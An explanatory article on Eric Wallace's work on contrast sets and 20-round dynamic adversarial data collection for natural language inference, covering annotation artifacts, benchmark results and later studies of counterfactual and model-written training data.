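# Eric Wallace on contrast sets and dynamic adversarial training data

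## Why language datasets mislead, and Wallace's part in two attempts to fix them

Eric Wallace is a computer scientist who studies how language models fail and how to make them more robust. Between 2020 and 2022 he co-authored two studies of how people should write the datasets used to train and test these models. One proposes that experts make small edits to test examples, producing groups called contrast sets. The other collects training examples over 20 rounds from people who are trying to fool a model, and retrains the model after every round. Both studies address the concern that a model can score well on a language test and still lack the ability its makers meant the test to measure.

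Wallace's share in the two papers is very unequal. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) has 26 authors. According to a footnote, Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute for AI led the project and the others, who include Wallace, are listed alphabetically. The paper's views therefore can't be credited to Wallace alone, and his place in the list doesn't show which part of the work he did. The 20-round study, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), is much more his own. He is the first of its four authors, and he did the work as an intern at Facebook AI Research during his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley. His advisers at Berkeley were Dawn Song and Dan Klein, according to a speaker biography from USENIX, the computing association, which also mentions earlier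 spells at Google, the Allen Institute and the University of Maryland. He now works at OpenAI, according to the affiliation listed in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-authored that tests whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks.

### How a dataset comes to have holes in it

A supervised language dataset is a long list of inputs with the right answers attached. Researchers usually hire crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, to write it. They then shuffle the examples and split them at random into a large training set and a small test set. Next, they take a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large amount of ordinary text, and train it further on the training set, a step called fine-tuning. They use the model's score on the test set, which it has never seen, as the measure of how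 well it does the task.

Both studies return repeatedly to natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. To create the best-known NLI dataset, Stanford's SNLI, workers each read a photo caption and wrote three sentences about it: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a worked example from the workers' instructions. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypotheses are that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction).

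People who have to write hundreds of such sentences will find shortcuts. They can write a true sentence by making the caption vaguer, so that a dog becomes an animal and a guitar becomes an instrument. They can write a merely possible one by adding a purpose or an adjective. For a false one, they can add "no" or "nobody", or say that the people in the picture are asleep, since that contradicts nearly any activity a photo might show. The worked example probably made matters worse, as "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts, which are traces of how people wrote the data that let a model guess the label without doing the task.

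They measured the effect of the artifacts by giving a simple text classifier only the hypotheses, without the premises. The classifier, which treats a sentence as a bag of single words and word pairs, picked the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, the classifier scored between 52% and 54%, against a baseline of about 35%. Since nobody can judge whether a premise entails a sentence without reading the premise, all the accuracy above the baseline comes from artifacts.

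To find words that give away the label, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label, log( p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ), which is high when a word appears with a label more often than expected by chance. They smoothed the counts heavily so that rare words would not dominate. No single word explains much. The five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI each occur in between 0.1% and 3.2% of the contradicting sentences. Length also helps predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments, perhaps because workers made many true sentences by deleting words from the caption. These clues are hard to remove partly because there are so many of them and each is small.

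Ordinary testing misses all this because a random split leaves the training and test data with the same gaps. Gardner and colleagues point out that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment examples, in either the training or the test data, though they are common in contradictions. ("Cat" is probably one of these words because so many of the photos show dogs.) Suppose a model learns the rule that any hypothesis containing "sleeping" is a contradiction. Given the premise "A cat is asleep on a sofa", it would wrongly label the hypothesis "A cat is sleeping" a contradiction. But SNLI has hardly any such pairs, so the rule barely lowers the model's test score. A bigger test set from the same pool would not help either. Gardner and colleagues call this kind of hole a systematic gap, and it also occurs outside NLI. In DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic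 over a paragraph, the most frequent answer to "How many...?" is 2.

To measure how far NLI models relied on the clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an easy part, which the classifier without premises had got right, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. The best of three NLI models of the time scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The large drop means that the overall score overstated the model's ability, but not that the model had learned nothing except artifacts. The hard part consists of examples on which the clues alone fail, and 72.7% is still about twice what guessing among three labels would give.

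Deleting the easy examples works less well than one might hope. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailing sentences, so it becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. The deleted examples also carry real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Because the individual examples are correct and the problem is their overall mix, Gururangan and colleagues suggested changing how people write the data, possibly with a system that flags overused tricks as they write.

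Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't help much either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the hidden-premise test on hypotheses written by language models. A classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses correctly predicted 72% of the labels in SNLI's test data and 88% in data from GPT-4. The machine-written hypotheses apparently contain the same patterns as the human-written ones, but more consistently.

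### Adversarial examples, contrast sets and adversarially collected data

Three different things go by similar names in this literature, and the dogs in the field can keep them apart.

An adversarial example is an input that a model handled correctly until someone altered it in a way that changed the model's answer but not the right answer. Suppose a model correctly labels the claim that there are animals outdoors as entailed, but changes the label to neutral when "outdoors" becomes "outside". The reworded sentence is an adversarial example only because of how that model behaves, and a different model might label both versions correctly.

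Like an adversarial example, a contrast set starts from an existing example, which Gardner and colleagues call the pivot, but here the small edit usually changes the correct answer. Changing "There are animals outdoors" to "There are animals indoors" switches the label from entailment to contradiction while keeping nearly all the wording, including any artifacts. Gardner and colleagues fairly describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, since they catch a model that changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same, while contrast sets catch a model that keeps its answer when the correct one changes. The experts who make the edits don't consult a model, because seeing its output would bias them towards that model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues do allow checking a model's behaviour on a few trial edits to decide which phenomena are worth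 the effort, as long as this is kept separate from creating the actual contrast sets.

In adversarial data collection, workers write new examples instead of editing existing ones. They test each example on a live model and earn a bonus when the model gets it wrong and other people get it right. Given the two running dogs, a worker might try "Neither dog is sleeping." That is certainly true, but it contains a negation and the word "sleeping", both of which models trained on SNLI learn to associate with contradiction. Researchers can use such examples for testing or training. When they retrain the model on each new batch and have workers try to fool the updated version, the procedure is called dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC), the subject of Wallace's 2021 study.

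### A model in the loop

Wallace had tried something close to this as a researcher at the University of Maryland. For *Trick Me If You Can*, published in a journal in 2019, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia enthusiasts to write questions for Quizbowl. In this competition, each question runs from obscure clues to easy ones, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As an author typed, the screen showed a machine's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced them. One author began a question about Johannes Brahms with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the machine got the answer at once because the name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. When the author replaced the name with a description of Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the machine guessed Chopin instead.

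In this way 115 authors produced 1,213 questions. They were no harder than usual for people. In a trial with 60 new questions and 60 standard ones, players answered 89.7% of the new ones correctly and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that could be chance, and buzzed in earlier on the new ones. Machines did far worse on the new questions. The accuracy of a neural model that no author had seen while writing fell from 54.1% on standard questions to 32.4% on the first batch of new ones. Studio Ousia's system, then the best in the field, had beaten a team of human experts 475–200 on regular questions, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable human team in a live match on the new ones.

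Some questions were written to fool a search-based system, which looks for matching text, and others to fool a neural network. Questions that fooled the search system also fooled neural models, but those that fooled the neural network mostly did not fool the search system. Gardner and colleagues' worry about the quirks of particular models therefore has some merit, although how much seems to depend on which model the questions are written against.

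Wallace and colleagues used their questions as a test. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of contest on a much larger scale, and to produce training data as well. A worker received a passage and a target label and wrote hypotheses until the model misjudged one or the tries ran out (five in the first round, ten later). Two other people checked each successful attack, and a third broke ties. The researchers then trained a new model on the new examples and older data and began again. Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. From the second round on, each turn used a model picked at random from several copies, so that workers could not simply exploit one copy's weak spot.

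The model became harder to fool. In the first round, 18.3% of the workers' attempts produced confirmed model errors, compared with 8.1% in the second. The rate rose slightly to 8.6% in the third round, which added news, fiction and other new kinds of text, but fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone. The new training data doesn't explain all of the decline, because Nie and colleagues also switched from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, after the first round.

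The benefit of the training is harder to judge. Adding all three rounds to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the new test sets from 32.8%, about what guessing would give, to 53.7%, while its SNLI accuracy went from 92.7% to 92.6%. A real gain in understanding might not show up on SNLI, because a model can do well there with the help of artifacts, so these results don't prove that the model learned only to handle the kinds of tricks it trained on. Settling the question would take test examples written neither to fool a model nor by hurried crowd workers, and Wallace and colleagues later had experts write such a set.

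Adversarial NLI led to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a public website where anyone could write examples to fool current models and immediately see how the models answered. It started with four tasks: question answering, sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and NLI, which continued Adversarial NLI with a fourth round. Wallace did not co-write the paper, but all three of his co-authors on the 20-round study (Adina Williams, Robin Jia and Douwe Kiela) did, and that study runs on Dynabench's code.

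Kiela and colleagues justify the platform partly as a better way to measure progress. Fixed benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, whereas the rate at which people can fool a model remains informative as models improve. They also argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems that will deal with people in critical settings. And they hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which each round's failures train a stronger model, which then forces the writers to find new failures. This hope was largely untested, since the hate speech project had gone through only four rounds and Adversarial NLI only three. The examples could also end up tailored to the models used to collect them. To reduce that risk, Kiela and colleagues put two models of different design in the loop for the fourth NLI round. Gardner's group had avoided the problem by building their contrast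 sets without a model in the loop.

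## How contrast sets work and what they showed

Gardner and colleagues picture every possible input for a task as a point in a space, with its correct label attached. A decision boundary is usually the surface that separates points with different labels. It is hard to say what such a surface would be for sentences, which are discrete, so they call the whole set of labelled points {(x, y)} the decision boundary. The part of it near a pivot x, the local decision boundary, is then

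{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where d measures how far apart two inputs are, ε is some small distance, and y′ is the correct label of x′. A contrast set is any sample from this local decision boundary, usually one in which the labels y′ differ from the pivot's label y.

A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every example right, including the pivot. Its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. This rule suits the problem of artifacts because when an edit changes the correct answer but leaves the artifacts in place, a model that relies on them will give the same answer before and after the edit, and one of those answers will be wrong. On a set of two examples, it would score 50% for accuracy and zero for consistency.

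### Building the sets

The definition does not specify the distance function d, and there is no obvious formula for it. Counting changed words would not work, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning or leave it as it was. Gardner and colleagues instead rely on experts to write inputs that are similar to the pivot but differ from it in a meaningful way. The experts' judgment determines both how distance is measured and which inputs are sampled. The drawback is that a contrast set depends on who made it. Two teams could write quite different edits of the same pivot, and no calculation would show which had stayed within ε.

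The experts should ideally be the people who made the dataset, as they know best what it was meant to test. They list the phenomena that matter for the task, draw pivots from the existing test set, edit each pivot to bring out one or more of the phenomena, and label the results. In NLVR2, for example, a model sees two photographs and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence is true. One pivot's sentence correctly says that two chow dogs, similar in colour and pose, are face to face in one of the photos. The researchers made it false by changing the dogs to cats, by changing two dogs to three, and by making the dogs differently coloured. They also kept the sentence and replaced a photo with a similar one from the web. The edits are supposed to stay within what the original test covered, because a contrast set is meant to test the same abilities more thoroughly.

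For most of the ten datasets in the study, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples. Edits for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, took about 15 minutes each. These edits changed which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to "ate", but if "forks" becomes "meatballs", the phrase belongs to "spaghetti". Few real sentences allow such a switch, and the annotator has to redo part of the grammatical analysis each time.

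### What happened to the scores

Gardner and colleagues took a model at or near the state of the art for each dataset, trained it on the original training data, and compared its score on the original test set with its score on the edited examples alone. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are out of date.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
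|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Tell positive film reviews from negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| English parsing | Attach a prepositional phrase | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Tell whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Do arithmetic over a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
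| Quoref | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The rows use different measures. For example, DROP and Quoref give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one, while ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match.

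Scores fell most on DROP, from 79.9 to 54.2. The researchers had edited its questions in three ways: they added a reasoning step, inverted the meaning (changing "shortest" to "longest", say), or changed the order of events. In a sample of 100 edits, the model did best on questions with an added step, at 67.5, and worst on those with reordered events, at 47.3, which suggests that the edits did not lower scores simply by making the questions harder. Reordering should hardly trouble a careful reader, but it would mislead a model that had learned a pattern in the original data, where questions about which event came first usually mention the events in the same order as the paragraph.

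Performance fell much less on IMDb, where accuracy dropped from 93.8% to 84.2% and the model classified both the original review and its edited version correctly in 77.8% of cases. Gardner and colleagues conclude that models already handled most of what this dataset was meant to test.

To see whether the edited examples were harder for people too, team members answered at least 100 original and 100 edited examples from each of four datasets, using only examples they had not edited themselves. Their scores barely changed on IMDb (94.3 to 93.9) and PERSPECTRUM (91.5 to 90.3), and fell a little on ROPES (76.0 to 73.0). On Quoref they fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so part of the model's 15-point drop there probably comes from harder or less clear questions. The check did not cover DROP, MC-TACO or parsing, which had the three largest drops, so it can't show whether harder questions contributed to those.

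### What consistency adds

A low consistency score can have two causes. The model may make scattered mistakes and fail many sets because each requires several correct answers. Or it may follow a fixed rule that cannot be right both before and after the edit. Comparing the score with what chance would produce helps distinguish the two.

Parsing is the clearest case because both accuracies come from the same 150 sentences, before and after editing. If the parser's mistakes on the two versions were independent, it would get both right in about 30% of the pairs (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right in 26 pairs, or 17.3%. Since it was right on 97 originals and 69 edited sentences, it got exactly one version right in 114 pairs, or 76%, compared with about 51% if its mistakes were independent. A parser that always attached the phrase to the same word, whatever the phrase's wording, would get exactly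 one version right in every pair.

Gardner and colleagues explain the result by saying that, given "demanded talks with", the parser seems to have a fixed bias toward attaching "with" to one of the two earlier words, whether the sentence continues with "local US commanders" or "great urgency". They write that it is "almost always unable" to change its attachment, which is slightly too strong given the 26 pairs it got right. But the parser scored 95.7% on the standard English benchmark. Any particular three-word sequence is rare, so an ordinary test set would be unlikely to expose the bias.

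On the other datasets, by contrast, consistency is close to what the same multiplication predicts. The prediction is 79% for IMDb, where the model scored 77.8%, and 77% for PERSPECTRUM, where it scored 78.8%. NLVR2's sets contain about two edits each, so its low score of 30.1% is close to the predicted 0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611, or about 29%. These estimates assume that the models did as well on the pivots as on the original test sets. In such cases, consistency adds little information beyond the drop in accuracy on the edited examples.

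### Why no model took part

Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing so that the sets would not reflect one model's quirks. This matters more for tests than for training data, because a test has to fairly evaluate models built after it was written.

For the same reason, they recommend publishing contrast sets together with a new dataset, before anyone has built models for it. The dataset's creators would then have to state in advance what would convince them that a model had the intended ability. They made their own ten sets after the original datasets were released, which they concede is second best. They also doubt that software could do the editing. A program can reword a sentence, but it would generally need to be able to do the task already to change the right answer reliably.

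The last objection is much weaker now that language models can do many of these tasks, but the worry about bias has held up better. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write questions and edits in the style of DROP and of CondaQA, a dataset about negation. Language researchers often judged that the model's work followed the guidelines better than the human originals, but it was generally easier for models. On DROP edits that add a reasoning step, OpenAI's o3-mini got both versions right 60% of the time when people had written them and 76% when GPT-4 Turbo had. Even using a model only to check examples can make a benchmark easier for models, according to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), which examines pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences in English and Quebec French.

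### What the study leaves open

Contrast sets can reveal a model's errors near a pivot, but passing one doesn't prove that the model handles every nearby input correctly. Nobody can write out all those inputs, so a model may pass the few edits in the set and fail on others. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that ordinary test sets have the same weakness. A consistency score is therefore at best an upper bound on how well a model matches the correct boundary.

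For the question of whether adversarial data makes models robust, the more important limit is that the study measured a weakness without testing a way to fix it. The researchers trained no model on contrast sets and did not compare adversarially collected training data with ordinary training data.

It does contain some indirect evidence. DROP and Quoref were collected using models to filter out questions that were too easy. For DROP, as Gill and colleagues note, a question counted only if BiDAF, an early question-answering system, could not answer it. Models trained on the resulting data still lost 25.7 points on DROP's contrast sets and 15.1 on Quoref's. This suggests that writing questions to defeat one fixed model is not enough to produce training data that makes later models robust to small edits. This is not a strong inference, because there is no unfiltered DROP to compare with, and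 Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing drops across datasets that differ in size, model and style of editing.

### Training on edited examples

Other researchers did try training on such edits. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Data that combines originals with such revisions is called counterfactually augmented data. Gardner's group later had experts edit the same film reviews for its IMDb contrast sets.

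A BERT model trained on 3,400 ordinary film reviews scored 90.2% on original test reviews and 86.1% on revised ones. When trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions, it scored 88.5% on the original test reviews and 95.1% on the revised ones. The gain on revised reviews is unsurprising given the training data, but the model also improved on unedited text from other sources: from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

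For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues tested only on SNLI and its revisions. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 original and edited pairs and tested it on MultiNLI, whose texts come from other sources. The model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and it did worse on examples with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis. One likely reason is that the edited pairs reuse much of the originals' wording, so the edited training set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

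Whether edits are worth buying then depends on their price. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this with BoolQ in *More Bang for Your Buck*, using Gardner's BoolQ contrast set as one of their tests. Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, so a group of one original and three edits costs 1 + 3r. At r = 0.33, their rough estimate of the real ratio, a budget of 1,500 units buys either 1,500 new questions or about 3,000 questions in groups of four. At r = 0.6 or below, the model trained on edits did better, with a 9% gain in robustness on the contrast set and a 4.5% gain on another dataset. When edits cost as much as new questions, it did only about as well, so the advantage came largely from having more data for the same money.

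This experiment also comes closest to linking the two methods that Wallace worked on. The workers had to keep editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the right answer, but they did not have to fool it. The training data was therefore collected with a model in the loop, while the test data was not. Per question, the edited data had no clear advantage over ordinary data.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and a worker turns a true hypothesis into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because only the verb changed when the label did, a model learns from that pair that the verb decides the label and that everything else, including the number of children, is irrelevant. The model may then miss that "three children" would also make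 the hypothesis false.

They prove a version of this for a simple linear model. Its inputs contain genuine signals, which always go with the label, and spurious ones, which may not. If the edits change every genuine signal, training on them removes all reliance on the spurious ones, but if they change only some, the unedited genuine signals look spurious too. When the genuine and spurious signals each have a total strength of 1 (measured as the squared length of their mean vector), augmentation is worse than no augmentation if the strength of the edited genuine signals is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77.

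Their experiments with RoBERTa support this. After training on SNLI edits that only insert words, it scored 79.3% on other insertions but 55.0% on edits that change a negation. Training on ordinary data gave 69.3% on the negation edits. The edits also strengthened an old artifact, since hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 70.0% after training on the full edited data and 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. BERT, a weaker model, scored about the same with either. Edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples of it.

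This may also explain why film reviews came out better than NLI. To turn a bad review into a good one, a worker has to change nearly every word that expresses a judgement, and so edits almost all the genuine signals. In NLI, changing a single word is often enough. The pattern also appears outside film reviews. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) reports gains on text from new sources, with mixed results on text like the training data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that looser, larger rewrites made better training data for sentiment than minimal edits did. If this explanation is right, the small edits that make a contrast set a precise test may make it less useful for training.

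### Current models

The DROP contrast sets remained difficult for several years. Gill and colleagues gave them to o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, which scored 84.3 on the original questions but answered every question correctly in only 53.5% of the sets. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 70.9 and 35.5%, below the specialised model of 2020, though Llama had seen only three worked examples and the older model had trained on the whole dataset. Far stronger models have since replaced o3-mini and Llama 3.3.

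In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 2,438 of the film review pairs from Kaushik's group in September 2026. Without special training, the models scored between 91.7% and 94.8%, about the level that Gardner's team had reached on its own IMDb examples. The share of pairs they got entirely right was within 0.8 percentage points of what it would be if their mistakes were independent. The models therefore show no sign of the parser's tendency to stick to one answer, and Wang and Song conclude that scoring by pairs adds very little for these reviews.

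New contrast sets can be just as easy for the best models. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether a system can tell misogynistic remarks in mixed Hindi and English from remarks that quote or condemn them. A frontier language model labelled all 416 items correctly, while simpler classifiers got both items right in at most 82% of the pairs. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) is a harder test, with 100 pairs of everyday questions in which changing one fact reverses the sensible course of action. It finds that accuracy on one question from each pair overstates how well models do on both. Its makers fixed the rule for accepting a pair before they queried any model, in keeping with the approach of Gardner's group.

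Small edits can also expose faults in models with excellent overall scores. Wang and Song gave the same four models hateful sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Like contrast sets, these sentences test a model close to a known example, but they are not strictly contrast sets because the right answer stays the same. All four models scored above 95% on the full benchmark, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, often with the explanation that the remark expressed only a personal dislike.

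## Twenty rounds of data collection against an improving model

Small expert edits had been more useful for exposing a model's weaknesses than for fixing them. Adversarially collected examples also had a mixed record as training data. Kiela and colleagues cite a comparison from Adversarial NLI in which replacing ordinary training examples with an equal number of adversarial ones improved the model, especially when the training set was small. But according to Wallace and colleagues, earlier projects of one to three rounds had fixed some types of error without necessarily improving models on anything except adversarial tests. They suspected that those projects had stopped too early, so they had writers try to fool the model for 20 rounds.

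There was also reason to expect that more rounds would do harm. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that selecting examples by a model's errors can leave out skills that the task requires but the model already has. They call this mode-seeking, as opposed to mass-covering, because the examples concentrate on a few weaknesses instead of covering the whole task. They were writing about test sets, but the concern applies equally to training data. If a model handles negation badly, workers who discover this will fill the round with negations, and a model will then be trained on little else.

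Wallace and colleagues argue that narrow data is a problem with short projects. Once the model has trained on examples that use negation, workers can no longer earn money with that trick and have to find another, such as counting or comparing dates. Each round may be narrow, but the rounds together could cover much of what the task involves.

Testing this idea on NLI as a whole would be too expensive, because people can write about any text. Even after the three much larger rounds of Adversarial NLI, people could still fool the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore limited the task to ten premise paragraphs, which workers used in every round. Each collection method produced 11,000 hypotheses, an average of 1,100 per paragraph, which is enough to cover many of the things one might say about a paragraph. This makes the experiment a narrower test than NLI in general, since it measures how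 well a model classifies new statements about ten texts after training on hundreds of labelled statements about each.

### One round, step by step

A worker received one of the paragraphs, wrote ten hypotheses about it, and saw the current model's prediction for each. Three to five other workers then labelled each hypothesis. The writer earned a bonus for every example that the model got wrong and the other workers confirmed. At the end of each round, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, the bigger version of the model used in Adversarial NLI, on everything collected so far. The next round used the new model.

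The relabelling matters because the easiest way to make a model "wrong" is to write something debatable. For example, if a passage says a ferry left port with 40 passengers, a worker might write "More than 30 people were on the ferry", which plainly follows, and earn a bonus if the model rejects it. "Fewer than 45 people were on the ferry" is a worse example. Some checkers would accept it, while others would object that the crew could bring the total to 45 or more, so we can learn little about a model from its answer.

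To measure the opposing model's effect, Wallace and colleagues ran three versions of the 20 rounds, each with 550 new hypotheses per round.

| Arm | Model in the loop | Written | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 11,000 | 7,684 | 69.9% |
| Static adversarial | Same model throughout | 11,000 | 7,102 | 64.6% |
| Dynamic adversarial | Retrained after each round | 11,000 | 6,911 | 62.8% |

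Comparing the standard and static arms shows the effect of giving people a model to fool, and comparing the static and dynamic arms shows the effect of updating that model. Without the static arm, nobody could tell whether an advantage for the dynamic arm came from the retraining or just from asking people to fool a model.

The adversarial arms lost more of their hypotheses, probably because people trying to fool a model tend to write borderline cases. As a result, the dynamic arm had about 10% less training data than the standard arm, so any advantage it showed was not due to having more data.

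### A test that favours no model

A model usually does best on examples like those it trained on, so testing each arm on its own kind of data would not have shown which arm's data was better. Three of the study's authors and five outside researchers therefore wrote 1,000 test examples by hand, with no model in the loop. They removed 21, leaving 979. People scored 93.2% on the test.

Adversarial NLI lacked this kind of test, though the test may still not be entirely neutral. Researchers who study language models know what the models tend to get wrong, and they may write about negation or quantities more often than an ordinary reader would. If so, the test would somewhat favor the adversarial arms, even though no model was involved in writing it. Some of the study's authors also helped write the test, but the five outside writers make it less likely that the set reflects one group's idea of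 a good question.

### What happened over the 20 rounds

For the first four rounds, the standard arm produced the best models. It then fell behind, and by the end the model trained on the dynamic data led with an accuracy of 84.4%.

Wallace and colleagues report that the model trained on dynamic data made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data. The dynamic model got 15.6% of the test wrong, so the standard model must have got about 15.6 / 0.74, or 21%, wrong. That is an accuracy of roughly 79%, so in absolute terms the difference is 5.5 percentage points. People scored 93.2%, which means the dynamic data closed a little under two fifths of the gap between the standard model and people.

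Could a gap of this size be luck? Wallace and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same examples and considers only those that exactly one of them gets right. If the dynamic model alone is right on b examples and the standard model alone on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and chance produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. On 979 examples, the two models made about 153 and 206 errors, so b − c is about 53. The sum b + c cannot exceed the total number of errors, 359. The statistic is therefore at least 53² / 359, or about 7.8, however much the two models' errors overlapped. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time.

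That accounts for luck in the choice of test examples, but not in the choice of workers, paragraphs or early tricks. Each arm ran once, and a second run with different people might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

The early lead of the standard arm matters almost as much as the final result. A team that stopped after three rounds would have concluded that adversarial collection makes training data worse, and for three rounds of this size it would have been right. This could explain why short projects had found so little benefit, but the explanation is incomplete because rounds vary in size. Four rounds here produced 2,200 hypotheses per arm, while a single round of Adversarial NLI collected tens of thousands. The study can't show whether the crossover depends on the number of model updates or the number of examples per paragraph.

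It also suggests collecting ordinary data first and bringing in a model once the ordinary data stops helping much, a cheaper design that none of the three arms used. Kiela and colleagues had already advised combining the two kinds of data in training, since adversarial examples differ so much from the inputs a model would normally receive.

### A harder opponent and a higher price

As the rounds went on, workers in the dynamic arm fooled the model less and less often. The researchers used the same pretrained model throughout, unlike in Adversarial NLI, so this decline is better evidence that the new data was helping. The decline is still weaker evidence than the expert test, because workers can tire or run out of ideas, which lowers the fooling rate even if the model has not improved.

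Dynamic data cost about twice as much per example as standard data. Kiela and colleagues had expected it to cost more, because many attempts fail to fool the model and the successful ones need checking. They also expected costs to rise each round as models became harder to fool.

The main result is harder to interpret because the three arms had the same number of written hypotheses but different budgets. For the cost of the dynamic arm, the researchers could have bought nearly twice as many standard examples, and the study did not test how well a model would have done with them. Cost favoured Khashabi's edited questions, but it counts against adversarial examples. The study shows that the model learned more from 550 hypotheses a round when the writers faced an improving model, but not that it learned more per dollar.

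Language models have since greatly reduced the work of writing examples. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) run a similar loop without human writers or checkers in *Learning What to Fail On*. Llama 4 Scout writes hypotheses, and the system keeps only those that a small RoBERTa model gets wrong and that three other language models all label as intended. It then groups these examples by type of failure and uses the effect of each retraining to learn which types are worth sampling. Llama wrote about 30,000 candidates with each of two methods for finding prompt examples. Filtering left 6,637 and 5,991, so the two datasets were about the size of Wallace's.

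Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. Training on about 685,000 machine-written examples that did not target the model's errors had raised the MultiNLI score only to 57.6%. The MultiNLI gain is less impressive than it looks because the starting score was so low, and the final score is still slightly below the one Joshi and He's RoBERTa model reached with a modest amount of ordinary data. A different system wrote the untargeted examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of targeting errors less cleanly than Wallace's three arms do.

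### Why the dynamic data may have worked better

Wallace and colleagues found that the dynamic examples were harder than the standard ones, used a wider range of words and sentence structures, and contained fewer annotation artifacts. These findings fit their account. A worker writing against a fixed model, or no model, can keep reusing one formula, such as taking a sentence from the paragraph and adding "not". When the model learns from each round, the formula stops working, and the worker has to find new words and more complicated constructions. Artifacts should also become less common, because if a word gives away the label in one round, the next model will learn to rely on it, and workers can then fool that model by using the word in examples with a different label.

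A classifier given only the hypotheses, as in Gururangan's test on SNLI, guessed the right label for 75.4% of the standard examples and 69.7% of the dynamic ones. Collecting data against a model that improved over 20 rounds lowered this accuracy only modestly, and a model can still do well on the resulting dataset without reading the paragraph.

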